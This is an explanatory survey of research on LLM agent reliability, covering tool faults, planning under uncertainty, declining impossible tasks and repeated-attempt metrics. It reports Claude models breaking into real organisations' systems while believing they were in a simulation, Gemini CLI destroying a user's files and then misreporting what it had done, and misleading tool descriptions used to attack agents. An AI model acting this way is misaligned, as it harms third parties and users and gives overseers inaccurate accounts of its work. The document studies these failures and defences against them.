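| Correct arguments | The agent searches for flights correctly but forgets about hotels |
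| Number of calls | The agent runs the same flight search ten times |
| Relevance of the results | The agent finds only useful facts but stops before it has them all |
| Exactly the right tools | The agent finds the right room price but counts only one night |

*What is Your Agent's GPA?* (Jia, Huang and colleagues, 2025) proposes separate scores for an agent's goal, plan and actions. These include scores for plan quality, tool choice, tool calls and how closely the agent follows its plan. Its definition of a good call is broader than PlanBench-XL's because the agent must also interpret the result correctly.

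They applied these categories to 570 errors that experts had marked in 117 runs by a research agent. An error could belong to several categories. Only 31 errors concerned the quality of the plan, compared with 126 departures from the plan, 197 poor choices of tool and 257 faulty calls. The experts had rated 74% of the departures and 61% of the poor tool choices as high-impact, but only 48% of the faulty calls. All the runs came from one system, so other agents may have a different mix of errors. But the results suggest that counting faulty calls would give too much weight to minor errors.

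Language models can apply most of these scores fairly consistently. When Jia and colleagues had Claude score the same runs five times, agreement between the scores was 0.91 for the choice of tools but 0.63 for the quality of the plan, the lowest of all the scores (1 is perfect agreement). The plan is therefore the hardest part to score reliably, at least without a list of constraints to check it against.

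A better measure of planning would start with the facts the best plan depends on. For each fact, it would record whether the agent looked it up, whether the agent still had it when writing the plan, and whether the plan used the right value. TravelPlanner's comparison of notebooks and Ask2Decide's record of the hidden facts an agent learned each cover part of this.

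## What happens when a tool returns something wrong?

A wrong answer in the usual format does more harm to a language agent's work than an error message. Agents don't build on an error message, but they often copy a wrong answer into the next tool call, and the mistake spreads through the rest of the task.

### Five kinds of fault

The table sorts tool faults by what the agent can see.

| Fault | What the agent sees | When it could notice | On the Vienna trip |
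|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit error | An error message | As soon as it reads the result | The hotel search reports that it is unavailable |
| Silent failure | A wrong or empty result that looks normal | When it compares the result with another source or with common sense | The search returns €95 for a room that costs €145 |
| Similar tool with a different function | An accurate description of something slightly different | Before the call, if it reads the description closely | A tool returns the hotel's average price for the year |
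| Half-completed action | A timeout, an error or even a success message | When it reads the true state afterwards | The site books Saturday night but not Sunday |
| Deliberate falsification | Text that somebody wrote to mislead it | Possibly never, from the text alone | A listing promises free cancellation that the hotel doesn't offer |

These categories overlap. If the site books only one of two nights and reports success, the half-completed action is also a silent failure. The software around a tool can also change one kind of fault into another. If a program catches an error and passes on an empty list, it turns an explicit error into a silent failure, and the agent may conclude that Vienna has no free rooms.

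### Blocking the tools an agent needs

In the second mode of PlanBench-XL, the retail benchmark, a program blocks some tools before each task, leaving only one or two valid routes to the answer. The blocked tools are the same for every model.

In the main version, three substitutes replace each blocked tool in the agent's search results. One returns an error message and another returns an impossible value. These two have names and descriptions that look just like the original's, so the agent can discover the fault only by calling them. The third does something related but different, and its description makes that clear.

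In June 2026, GPT-5.4 answered 51.9% of the tasks correctly with no tools blocked, and about 30% with one route left. The score fell to 11.4% when Liu and colleagues left only the longest route open. That last drop reflects both the blockage and the length of the route, because accuracy also falls on longer routes when every tool works. Comparing these runs with tasks that had only one long route from the start would show how much of the difficulty comes from noticing the blockage and changing course.

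Liu and colleagues tested which fault does the most harm by blocking the same tools each time and changing only how the substitutes behaved. All four models in this test were least accurate when the substitutes failed silently.

The agents' next steps help explain why. When all three substitutes were available, the agents rarely called the one with a different function. It made up at most 3% of the substitutes that any model called, and GPT-5.4 never called it. No agent used an explicit error message as an input to a later call, but after a silent failure, agents used the false value in a later call 42.2% of the time. The figure was 55.9% for GPT-5.4 and 75.5% for Llama-3.3-70B.

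Silent failures could do more damage outside the benchmark. The false values in PlanBench-XL are meant to be impossible, so a careful agent could reject them by common sense, whereas the outdated price of €95 is plausible. PlanBench-XL also rejects any call that contains a value from a faulty tool, which gives the agent another chance to notice the error, but a real booking site would accept the wrong hotel's number and book a room there.

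Explicit errors also caused trouble. Some agents kept searching for tools that could use the result the failed call should have produced, and others probably turned to less reliable tools. When the substitutes returned only explicit errors, PlanBench-XL still rejected 9.7% of calls for using unreliable values, compared with an average of about 2% across GPT-5.4, Gemini-3.5-Flash, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Llama-3.3-70B when no tools were blocked. Agents didn't reuse error messages, so most of the rejected values must have come from the openly unreliable tools that the benchmark always contains.

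More searching helped little. Whenever an agent tried to finish with a wrong answer, Liu and colleagues told it to keep exploring, up to five times per task. Most models gained less than five percentage points, even though a real system wouldn't know when an answer was wrong and so couldn't give this help as reliably. As in the runs without blocking, the agents often had what they needed. In 71.1% of the unproductive calls in failed runs, the agent had already found a working tool that would have brought it closer to the answer.

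### Noisy observations in a changing world

A faulty tool in PlanBench-XL is faulty every time, but real tools may be wrong only occasionally. In the grid game that Pezeshkpour and Hruschka published in February 2026, an agent must collect three key fragments and leave through a door. Up to 20% of the 25 squares it sees may be misread, and up to 10% of its moves fail at random. The conditions change every 25 steps, the game moves the agent to another square every 50 steps, and the agent's actions become less reliable after 100. The agent's prompt includes a warning that observations may be misleading and that the environment can change.

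The best success rate was 50% on a 6 × 6 board (Gemini 3 Pro), 42% on 8 × 8 (Gemini 3 Flash) and 38% on 10 × 10 (Gemini 3 Pro). Each score comes from only 50 games, so a 12-point difference could easily be due to chance.

Pezeshkpour and Hruschka also tested noise with every other difficulty removed. Gemini 3 Flash did worse at high noise levels, but GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro did best at moderate ones. Pezeshkpour and Hruschka suggest that some noise may help a model adapt. Chance is a simpler explanation, because they ran only five games at each noise level, so a single win changes the score by 20 points.

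The four stronger models spent energy on seeing further or revealing hidden squares mostly in the first few steps and then almost stopped, although the board kept changing. Some of this decline is sensible, because energy is limited and fewer squares remain hidden. But it also suggests that agents look for facts they know they lack and seldom recheck the ones they have. Outdated records in Ask2Decide were hard to catch for a similar reason.

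GPT-5 mini checked most in the early steps. On the largest board, it won 30% of its games and needed an average of 41.7 steps to win. GPT-5.2 won 26% and needed 85.2 steps. Early checking may have saved GPT-5 mini some detours, but the two models differ in other ways.

### When the reply and the true state disagree

An agent can safely repeat a failed hotel search because searching changes nothing, but repeating a booking is riskier. If the connection drops after the hotel's site receives the request, the agent sees a timeout even though the site may have booked the room. If the agent tries again, it may pay for two rooms.

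Mansoor, Phadke and Rana (2026), in *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures*, describe a tool call by four things: the action a, the reply r, the true state S before the action and the true state S′ after it. They call a tool atomic if r accurately reports the change from S to S′. Real tools can break this rule in four ways:

- The action goes through, but the reply never arrives.
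- The action goes through, but a check made straight afterwards reads an old copy of the data.
- Only part of the action goes through, and the reply may still report success.
- The action fails because someone else has changed the state since the agent last looked, for example by taking the last room.

Their remedy is a program that sits between the agent and its tools. It works like this:

1. The program sends the action with an idempotency key, an identifier that allows the receiving system to recognise a repeated request and carry it out only once.
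2. If the reply clearly reports success or failure, the program accepts it.
3. If the reply is unclear, the program waits and then runs a checker, which reads the true state without changing it.
4. If the checker finds that the action went through, the program reports success. If the checker finds that it didn't, the program sends the action again with the same key. If the checker can't tell, the program waits and tries again, up to a fixed limit.

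The checker has to test the whole result. For the Vienna hotel, it should confirm both nights, the dates and the price. If it confirmed only that a booking existed, it would accept a booking for one night.

Mansoor and colleagues tested this on two simulated office tasks, using Google's Gemini Flash-Lite. In one task, the agent registers a customer, sets the customer's status to active and sends one welcome message. In the other, it records an invoice. At the highest fault level, the probabilities were 35% for timeouts, 25% for delayed updates, 15% for partial success and 10% for conflicts. Each row compares 25 runs of an agent that retried immediately with 25 runs of one that checked first.

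| Task and fault level | Success, retrying at once | Success, checking first | Runs with duplicates, retrying at once | Runs with duplicates, checking first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer, low | 92% | 100% | 20% | 0% |
| Customer, medium | 84% | 100% | 44% | 16% |
| Customer, high | 64% | 100% | 72% | 20% |
| Invoice, low | 100% | 100% | 32% | 0% |
| Invoice, medium | 96% | 96% | 52% | 16% |
| Invoice, high | 96% | 100% | 76% | 20% |

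Checking first clearly reduced duplicates, especially at the highest fault level. The improvement in success was statistically significant only for the customer task at that level. The success score also doesn't reflect all of the damage. At the highest level, every run that checked first counted as a success, though a fifth had repeated an action. Some of these duplicates probably occurred because the checker read data that hadn't yet been updated.

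The comparison makes the remedy look better than it should, because the other agent's prompt told it to retry without checking and to leave out idempotency keys. Without those instructions, that agent might have checked before retrying.

In a separate test on the customer task, Mansoor and colleagues compared the full method with a version that checked but never retried. The agent that retried at once succeeded in about 58% of runs and created duplicates in about 42%. Checking without retrying led to about 80% success and 20% duplicates, and the full method to about 72% and 28%. The benefit therefore seems to come from the check. A retry can repair a real failure, but it also adds another chance for something to go wrong.

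The main drawback is that someone has to write a checker for every type of action. Each unclear reply also adds a wait and at least one extra read, though Mansoor and colleagues don't report how much time or computing this takes. For an expensive action, the check is easily worth it. If half of all timeouts hide a completed booking that can't be cancelled, immediately retrying a €290 hotel booking wastes an average of €145 per timeout.

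However, the procedure accepts any reply that clearly reports success, so it would miss a mistaken one-night booking that the site reported as complete. Catching that error would require checking the result of every important action, whatever the reply.

### How Gemini CLI lost a user's files

In July 2025, a user lost files because a check of this kind was missing. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1178* identifies the user as Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was trying out Gemini CLI, Google's coding agent, which runs commands on the user's computer. According to Slashdot, Gupta works for the cybersecurity firm Cyware and isn't a developer. Gupta wanted to move the files from earlier coding experiments into a new folder called "anuraag_xyz project".

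A press report archived by the AI Incident Database describes an agent that recognised it couldn't rename the folder it was working in and proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. This was a sensible start, but the command to create the folder failed, and the agent carried on as though the folder existed.

The move commands then overwrote all but one of the files. If a destination folder doesn't exist, a move command can treat the folder's name as a new name for the file. The first file takes that name, and each later file replaces the one before it until only the last is left.

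Gupta looked for the new folder on the desktop and couldn't find it. After several failed searches, the agent reported that it had lost the data. In its last message, it wrote that the command to create the folder "likely failed silently" and that the moves had sent the files to "an unknown location". The online discussion of *I watched Gemini CLI hallucinate and delete my files*, Gupta's first-hand account published as anuraag2601, quotes this message. Attempts to undo the damage also failed. Gupta had described the loss in a GitHub post that has since been deleted, according to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*.

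The agent guessed that the files were in an unknown place, but according to the incident record, they had been overwritten. Even while apologising, the agent apparently didn't know the state of the disk. It also blamed the first mistake on a silent failure, whereas according to the record, the agent misinterpreted a failed command.

In either case, listing the folder's contents after the first command would have shown that the new folder was missing before any file moved. The procedure from Mansoor and colleagues would have helped only if the reply to that command had been unclear. A better rule for this case is to check the state before any action that can't be undone, because the later moves depended on the first command having worked.

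A user of Cursor, another coding tool, reported a similar loss in *Agent bulk rename destroyed 883 files (bash regex in zsh)*. The agent wrote a renaming command for bash, a program that runs typed commands, but ran it in zsh, a similar program. The part meant to supply the new names came out empty, so about 883 images received the same name and each overwrote the one before. The agent was wrong about the system it was using, though no tool was broken, and renaming a single file first would probably have exposed the mistake. Neither report can show how often such losses happen, since nobody counted the runs that went well.

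### False tool descriptions

An agent cannot tell whether a tool description is true just by reading it, because it usually has no other information about what the tool does.

*Think Twice Before You Act* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) explains why scanning tool descriptions for suspicious wording doesn't solve the problem. A scanner that looks for mentions of other tools will miss descriptions that mislead in subtler ways, and it will reject honest ones, such as a payment tool's instruction to confirm the user's identity first. The model rereads the descriptions at every step, so a false one can affect how the agent uses other tools even if the agent never calls the tool it describes.

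Tool-Guard, a defence against false tool descriptions, judges the agent's proposed calls instead of the descriptions. Before a call runs, a language model checks whether it fits the user's request and the steps taken so far, and whether its details, such as the account number for a payment, come from the user's request or an earlier tool result. Neither check includes the tool descriptions, so a false description can't influence them directly.

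If a call fails either check, Tool-Guard doesn't run it and moves the tool to a separate list, even though the tool itself may work as described. In the isolated planning step, the agent then plans its next action twice, seeing only one of the two lists each time, and Tool-Guard chooses from the calls the agent proposes. Every tool remains available, but a false description on one list can't influence how the agent uses a tool on the other.

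Shi and colleagues tested Tool-Guard on AgentDojo, a benchmark of 97 tasks in banking, messaging, travel and office work. With the defence, attacks on three models succeeded 0.4–1.5% of the time, averaged over five runs per model. Without it, attacks on one of the three, GPT-4o-mini, succeeded 10.3% of the time. All the models tested are old by late-2026 standards, so newer ones may respond differently.

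A further experiment with GPT-4o separated the effects of the checks and the isolation. Attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time both with the full defence and with the checks alone. But the checks alone reduced the share of ordinary tasks completed from 72.2% to 55.7%, and the share completed under attack from 58.8% to 26.8%. The checks block the harmful calls, and isolated planning lets the agent continue with the user's task afterwards.

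Agents defended by Tool-Guard used about 1.45 times as many tokens (the units of text a model processes) as undefended agents and took about 3.7 times as long. Attacks still disrupted their work. With Tool-Guard, Gemini 2.5 Flash completed 61.8% of tasks without an attack and 38.2% under attack.

Tool-Guard offers little protection against false data. Its second check accepts any detail that comes from an earlier tool result, so a forged hotel price would pass.

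## Should an agent act before it has seen enough?

An agent can reasonably act on an assumption that is probably right if a mistake would be easy to undo. Otherwise it should usually check first, and if checking can't settle the question, it should ask the user or decline the task.

The value of information gives a simple rule for a single assumption. Suppose the assumption is wrong with probability q, acting on it would then lose L, and an accurate check costs c. The agent should check first if

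c < q × L

An agent should therefore check first when checking takes little time or computing, when it has little reason to trust its assumption, or when it can't undo the action. Suppose the Vienna agent is 90% sure that it can find a private room within the budget and is about to buy a non-refundable flight for €230. Buying first has an expected loss of 0.1 × €230 = €23, while a hotel search takes a few seconds of computing, so it should search first. If the airline refunds tickets for 24 hours, L is close to zero. Buying first may then be better, because the seat could sell out during the search, and c has to include that risk.

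### Finding a coin in an unknown building

An agent's commitment is how far ahead it plans on facts it has assumed but not observed. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Planning Commitment of LLM under Partial Observability*, measured its effects in October by having an agent search for a coin in a nine-room building. The agent knows which room it is in and which room holds the coin, but not how the rooms connect. A move in an impossible direction leaves the agent where it was. Across the 100 floor plans, the shortest route to the coin averages about three moves.

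In some runs, the agent also receives ten statistics about the floor plans. For example, room 1 is directly north of room 9 in 84% of them, and room 2 is directly east of room 1 in 86%. Suppose the agent starts in room 9 and the coin is in room 2.

- **A cautious agent** uses only the connections it has observed. It sees which rooms adjoin room 9, plans a move into one of them, and calls the model again once it can see further.
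- **A bold agent** assumes the missing connections and writes a complete plan, which is to go north, go east and take the coin. If a move fails, it writes a new plan from wherever it is standing.

If the two connections were independent, the bold plan would work the first time in 0.84 × 0.86 = 72% of cases, using one model call. The table shows the average number of failed attempts and model calls per problem. Every agent in the table found the coin in at least 99 of the 100 buildings.

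| Model | Cautious | Bold, no statistics | Bold, with statistics |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Flash | 0.03 failed, 4.23 calls | 3.10 failed, 4.09 calls | 1.47 failed, 2.47 calls |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 0.09 failed, 4.43 calls | 2.69 failed, 3.68 calls | 1.51 failed, 2.51 calls |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.00 failed, 4.45 calls | 2.61 failed, 3.61 calls | 1.62 failed, 2.62 calls |

With the statistics, bold agents used a little over 40% fewer calls than cautious ones but made about one and a half more failed attempts per problem. Dividing the calls saved by the extra failures shows that boldness is worthwhile only if a failed move does less harm than about 1.1 to 1.4 extra model calls. Without the statistics, that threshold falls to between 0.05 and 0.3 calls. Boldness is a good choice in this building because a failed move does no damage, but most failed bookings do some.

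The cautious agents never received the statistics, so the 40% saving combines the benefits of having them and of committing to a full plan. A cautious agent that used the statistics only to decide which room to try first might also save calls, but Huang and colleagues didn't test one.

They also ran a household task, in which an agent has to find an object, such as a pair of slippers, and move it to another room. The agent gets no statistics and must rely on common sense about where people keep things. Bold agents running on DeepSeek-Flash and Qwen3.8-27B used 33% and 38% fewer calls, respectively, than cautious ones, and again failed more often.

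### Treating likely facts as certain

In another version of these agents, the model describes the building in PDDL, a formal language for planning problems, and a conventional solver finds the route. A bold agent of this kind has to write its guesses as facts, because its form of PDDL can't express that a connection is 86% likely.

Huang and colleagues conclude that models treat the statistics nearly as facts. Their main evidence is that the models often wrote high-probability connections into the PDDL without observing them. This is weak evidence on its own, because a bold agent has to guess and should choose the most likely connections.

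A control experiment that gave bold agents the complete map provides better evidence. The statistics were useless to these agents, yet adding them reduced DeepSeek-Flash's success rate from 100% to 94% and Gemini-3-Flash's from 98% to 91%. Five of DeepSeek's plans and six of Gemini's failed because they contradicted a connection on the map, a mistake neither model had made without the statistics. While exploring without a map, Gemini also sometimes put back a likely connection that it had already found to be missing.

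The researchers calculated all the statistics from the same 100 floor plans, so the statistics were accurate and the experiment can't show how much harm false ones would do. But if a true statistic can override a map, an agent might well keep believing a false one after seeing evidence against it.

Caution about unseen facts doesn't prevent other errors. The cautious PDDL agent running on DeepSeek-Flash averaged 1.59 failed attempts per problem, almost always because it hadn't updated its own location. On the household task, cautious PDDL agents failed more attempts than bold ones.

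### Starting boldly and becoming cautious

One of two compromises Huang and colleagues tried is a "fixed" hybrid, which starts boldly and becomes cautious after a set number of failures. With the statistics, the fixed hybrids that wrote their own plans averaged 1.01 to 1.09 failed attempts and 2.71 to 2.99 calls per problem. They had about 30% fewer failures than the bold agents but made 10–16% more calls.

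A "free" hybrid lets the model choose how far to commit. With the statistics, its results were close to a bold agent's. Without them, DeepSeek-Flash's failures per problem fell from 3.10 to 1.08 and Qwen's from 2.61 to 1.18, so these two models were more careful when they had less information. Gemini's failures fell less, from 2.69 to 2.16.

The fixed hybrid is a poor choice when the first mistake could be serious, because it becomes cautious only after it has failed. An agent that buys non-refundable tickets needs to start cautiously and become bolder only after it has checked the facts that matter.

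### Planning all the look-ups in advance

An agent can plan a whole task without assuming any facts it hasn't seen. Suppose a user asks whether Google or the parent company of Instagram has more employees. The agent can plan to look up Google's employee count, find Instagram's parent company, look up that company's employee count and compare the two numbers. The third step refers to the result of the second, so the agent doesn't have to guess the parent company's name.

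*Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?* (Otani, Bhutani and colleagues, 2026) compared planning all tool calls in advance with choosing one call at a time, using four models and five sets of questions about databases and Wikipedia. The whole-plan agent wrote a new plan only if a call failed or returned nothing valid. Accuracy was similar in most cases, and the whole-plan agent generally processed a third to a half as many input tokens. With GPT-5-mini on one set, it answered 90.1% of questions correctly using about 21,000 input tokens per question, compared with 91.2% and about 97,000 for the step-by-step agent.

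The largest differences came from particular models. Gemini-3-Flash did 15 and 17 points worse step by step on two of the sets, partly because it tended to get stuck repeating an identical call. On three sets, it did this in 29–46% of questions, compared with at most 6% when it planned the whole task. Having to write out the rest of the plan may have made it more likely to try something else. But Qwen3-235B did ten points better step by step on the Wikipedia questions.

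Otani and colleagues also made the tools harder to use, for example by requiring exact database terms. In most cases, whole-plan and step-by-step agents lost similar amounts of accuracy, so checking after every step gave no general protection. But these changes mostly produced empty results, which trigger a new plan. An outdated hotel price of €95 would not trigger one, and the whole-plan agent would use it in every later step. A step-by-step agent has a chance to question the price, though the agents in PlanBench-XL often reused false values.

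The questions also had definite answers, and looking things up had no side effects. An agent arranging a trip could likewise plan its searches in advance, then decide what to book after seeing the results.

### When the agent learns by proposing a plan

Sometimes an agent can discover a constraint only by breaking it. *AdaPlanBench* (Liu, Qian and colleagues, 2026) contains 307 household tasks with hidden constraints. An agent asked to remove the wrinkles from a suit might propose ironing it, then learn that the house has no iron or that the user worries about tools that get very hot. It then proposes another plan. Tasks at the middle difficulty level average about 20 constraints from the household and 22 from the user.

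Proposing a plan early makes sense here because a rejected proposal does no damage and reveals a fact. In June 2026, the models that uncovered the most constraints per turn also tended to score highest, with correlations of about 0.9 across ten models. Liu, Qian and colleagues suggest that these models try more varied plans. But longer plans that mention more tools would also uncover more constraints, so the correlation doesn't prove that variety is the cause.

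GPT-5 solved the most tasks, 67.75%. Gemini-3.1-Pro solved only 34.53%, although 91.21% of its runs ended with a plan that broke no constraint. To count as a solution, a plan must also score at least 4 out of 5 with language-model judges for feasibility, physical plausibility, effectiveness and safety, and many plans that broke no constraint probably wouldn't have worked.

Forgetting explains only part of the failure. Listing every revealed constraint at each turn generally raised the share of plans that broke none by 5–15 percentage points. But for three of the four models, the share of solved tasks rose by less than three points. The researchers also told models which quality scores were too low and let them revise. The models then solved about 10% more tasks, but the share of plans that broke no constraint fell by 20–40 points. The models often fixed one fault by breaking a constraint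 they had already met.

### Recognising an impossible request

Some requests are beyond the agent's tools. In one of the 100 impossible requests in TravelBench, the benchmark from *Beyond Itinerary Planning*, a driver stuck at a closed road wants to know when the traffic clears, but the agent can't see road conditions or send alerts. Other requests lack necessary information or have no clear purpose. The agent is instructed to reply with a fixed label when it can't complete a request, and only its first reply counts.

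Models' ability to decline was largely unrelated to their ability to help. The table gives results published in July 2026 for older models. The last two columns are quality scores out of 100 from a language-model judge, reduced for faulty tool calls.

| Model | Impossible requests declined | Requests it can handle alone | Requests that need a conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2-0925 | 94.0% | 61.6 | 50.0 |
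| GPT-5.1 | 80.0% | 73.8 | 71.3 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 51.3% | 83.3 | 82.8 |
| GPT-4.1 | 35.0% | 70.9 | 65.6 |

A model can apparently judge that a task is impossible when asked directly, and still attempt it when told to do it. The researchers kept only impossible requests that three models, including GPT-5.1 and the thinking version of Qwen3-235B, had all labelled impossible. Acting as agents, GPT-5.1 declined 80% of these requests and Qwen3-235B declined 51.7%.

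If a test contains only requests that an agent should decline, an agent that declines everything scores 100%. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by using 263 pairs of tasks. In each pair, the agent should act on one task but not on the other, which differs by a single change to the request, the tools or the data. An agent gets credit only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always declines scores zero. In July 2026, Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest score of 17 models, 59.5%, and 13 models scored below 50%.

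Some agents declined a request only after carrying out part of it. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled first, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the traveller without a flight. One search for seats before cancelling would have saved the original booking. This is the clearest case for caution, because reporting the problem afterwards doesn't restore the ticket.

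### Search, ask or commit?

*Agents' Last Doubt*, the October 2026 study that restarts an environment from saved points, compares four choices an agent might have at the same moment. It can ask the user, search, make a change it can undo, or make one it can't. The researchers recorded 3,115 outcomes from 1,036 such moments. They scored each outcome as

utility = success − λ · interaction cost − η · critical error

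A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required authorisation. With λ and η both set to 1, the researchers compared simple rules with whichever single choice worked best in each of 120 divisions of the data.

| Rule | Difference in utility |
|---|---|
| Trained controller | +0.009 |
| Always search | −0.007 |
| Always act | −0.039 |
| Always ask | −0.165 |
| Always commit | −0.210 |

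Always searching was a good default and did almost as well as a controller trained on the outcomes. The low score for asking depends partly on how heavily the researchers weighted each interaction, and asking would look better if the user were the only source of a fact, as in Ask2Decide. The small differences are also uncertain, because the best choice changed in 345 of 725 moments when the researchers repeated the process three times. The penalty for always committing is too large to be explained by this variation.

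Overruling the agent too often lowered its score. When the controller stayed active for the whole task, it intervened in 93% of decisions, and the overall score of a Qwen3-8B agent fell by 0.071. When the controller handed control back after making the same choice three times in a row, it intervened in 23% of decisions, and the score rose by 0.034. But critical errors increased in every such test for which the researchers reported them, so the higher score didn't mean the agent was safer.

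### When the simulation was real

Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes agents that acted on a false account of their surroundings. In security tests, Claude models were told in their instructions that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. In four incidents, they gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems.

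Anthropic found two faults in the models' behaviour. In "biased reasoning", a model interprets evidence in ways that justify continuing. "Recklessness" is a tendency to keep pursuing a task even when this could cause harm. The three incidents that Anthropic has examined in depth involved different beliefs:

- Claude Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote that its surroundings were simulated, despite strong evidence that they were real. When the researchers showed separate copies of the model the same tool results one at a time, the copies were much more likely to recognise a real system.
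- An internal research model tested whether the internet was real and wrongly concluded that it was a complete replica. It later realised its mistake and stopped, but when the researchers reran the model from points in the record, it usually carried on.
- Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. It almost never tested this assumption. In reruns with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, it went ahead much less often.

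The statement about the simulation was false, unlike the statistics in the coin search, but in both cases the models gave too much weight to the information in their instructions and too little to what they observed. A wrong belief may not fully explain what Mythos 5 did, though. When the researchers gave it clearer evidence that the system was real, it became more likely to acknowledge possible harm but still continued, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In July, Anthropic had described the incidents as closer to operational failures, partly because the models kept referring to a simulation. It now thinks it relied too much on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

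Such cases appear to be rare. Anthropic scanned about 481 million records and found no others as serious, and it considers this behaviour unlikely in ordinary use. In a simulation of the Mythos 5 incident, that model was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with about 30% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1. The newer models acted only after stating, correctly, that their surroundings were simulated, so the 30% may not apply to real systems.

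Mythos 5 sometimes responded to signs of a real system by noting that its next step would work whether the system was real or simulated. But the step would harm someone only if the system was real, so the agent should have compared the consequences in each case. When the potential harm L is large, even a small probability q of being wrong makes q × L greater than the loss from stopping to check. The agent also needs a way to stop. In the fourth incident, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task.

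## Does an agent that succeeds once succeed again?

An agent that succeeds once often fails when given the same task again. It may produce a correct plan for a trip to Vienna today and exceed the budget on the same request tomorrow. Language models choose their words partly at random, and a small difference early in a run can lead to different searches and a different plan. In a 2026 test on office tasks, the most consistent agent succeeded in 66.5% of its attempts but solved only 47.5% of the tasks in all 20 attempts at each.

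### Two ways to count repeated attempts

The measure pass@k is the probability that an agent succeeds in at least one of k attempts at the same task. Its counterpart pass^k, which Yao, Shinn and colleagues introduced with τ-bench in 2024, is the probability that the agent succeeds in all k. Both equal the ordinary success rate when k is 1, but as k grows, pass@k rises and pass^k falls.

Researchers had used pass@k for code generation, where a program can test every attempt and keep one that works. An agent handling a customer's refund usually gets one attempt, so Yao, Shinn and colleagues wanted to know how often an agent given the same request repeatedly would handle it correctly every time.

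If an agent succeeds 90% of the time on every task, its pass^8 is 0.9⁸, or about 43%, while its pass@8 is 1 − 0.1⁸, or almost exactly 100%. The pass^8 calculation is the same as the one for compounding errors, with attempts in place of steps.

In practice, researchers estimate both measures from recorded runs. If an agent succeeds in c of n runs on a task, the estimates are

pass^k = average over tasks of C(c, k) / C(n, k)

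pass@k = 1 − average over tasks of C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. The fraction in the formula for pass^k is the share of all possible groups of k runs that contain no failure. If an agent succeeds in nine of ten runs, there are 45 ways to choose eight of them, and nine of these leave out the failure. The estimate is therefore 9/45, or 20%.

That looks too low for an agent with a true success rate of 90%, but the same agent will get all ten runs right about 35% of the time, which gives an estimate of 100%. Over many sets of ten runs, the estimates average 43%, the correct value. The simpler formula (c/n)ᵏ gives 43% for nine successes in ten but averages 55% over many sets, which is too high.

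### Why unequal difficulty raises pass^k

Real tasks differ in difficulty. The table shows three agents that each succeed in 90% of their attempts overall.

| How the successes fall | pass^8 | pass@8 |
|---|---|---|
| 90% on every task | 43% | almost 100% |
| 100% on half the tasks, 80% on the other half | 58% | almost 100% |
| Always on 90% of tasks, never on the rest | 90% | 90% |

Pass^8 rises because easier tasks raise it more than harder tasks lower it. A task with a 90% success rate has a pass^8 of 43%. Pass^8 is 57 points higher, at 100%, for a task that always succeeds, but only 26 points lower, at 17%, for one with an 80% success rate.

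Differences in difficulty between tasks can greatly raise pass^8, the chance that an agent succeeds on all eight attempts at a task. In 2024, GPT-4o succeeded on about 61% of τ-bench's retail tasks. If all the tasks had been equally hard, its pass^8 would have been 2%, but Yao, Shinn and colleagues measured about 25%.

A company that handles 1,000 different requests should expect about 100 failures from any of the three agents in the table. A higher pass^k here means that the failures are easier to predict, not that there are fewer of them. If an agent always fails on the same tasks, the company can find those tasks by testing and give them to a person. This wouldn't work with the agent that succeeds 90% of the time on every task, because every customer faces the same risk of failure.

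### Twenty attempts at the same office task

*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) describes ThinkingBox, a Microsoft test environment, and 507 tasks run in it. The tasks cover online retail, hotel bookings, car insurance and internal support at a bank and a consulting firm. The agent receives the company's policy, along with tools for reading and changing the company's records. A simulated user makes a short request and gives further facts only when the agent asks. The hotel tasks take an average of 8.8 actions.

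At the end of each run, code compares the database with the one correct final state. The agent fails if it misses a required change, makes one incorrectly, or changes anything else. A grader that read only the conversation could miss such failures. In an example from Microsoft's *How we built ThinkingBox to measure whether agents finish the job*, an agent tells a traveller that it has added a request for a quiet room, but the booking's special requests field is still empty.

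Each model attempted every task 20 times, always starting from the same records.

| Model | Average success | Solved all 20 times | Solved sometimes | Never solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% | 31.6% | 20.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 65.4% | 25.2% | 65.9% | 8.9% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 16.2% | 70.6% | 13.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 58.3% | 45.6% | 25.4% | 29.0% |
| Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 13.4% | 80.5% | 6.1% |
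| Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 7.5% | 81.9% | 10.7% |

The share of tasks solved all 20 times is the unbiased estimate of pass^20. This estimate is zero for any task with even one failure, so it barely distinguishes the weaker models. Li and colleagues therefore use (c/20)²⁰, where c is the number of times a task was solved. Their formula gives higher figures, such as 17.6% for Kimi-K3. But their published figure for Claude Opus 5 equals the exact share in the table, so their column may mix the two methods.

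GPT-6 Astra and Kimi-K3 had almost the same average success rate, but GPT-6 Astra succeeded on every attempt at more than three times as many tasks. Kimi-K3 solved 94% of the tasks at least once, compared with 71% for GPT-6 Astra. Kimi-K3 would be the better choice if a program could check each attempt and undo the failures. That is often impossible for hotel bookings, because a failed attempt may already have charged the traveller. Claude Opus 5, the best model overall, succeeded 50.0% of the time on hotel tasks, compared with 68.1% for GPT-5.4.

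Twenty successes in a row don't prove that an agent will always succeed, because an agent with a true success rate of 86% on a task still has about a 5% chance of that result. Some failures also have causes other than the model. The simulated user words its replies differently from run to run, and Li and colleagues count technical errors, such as a failed connection to the model, as failures. One such error in 20 runs removes a task from the "all 20 times" column.

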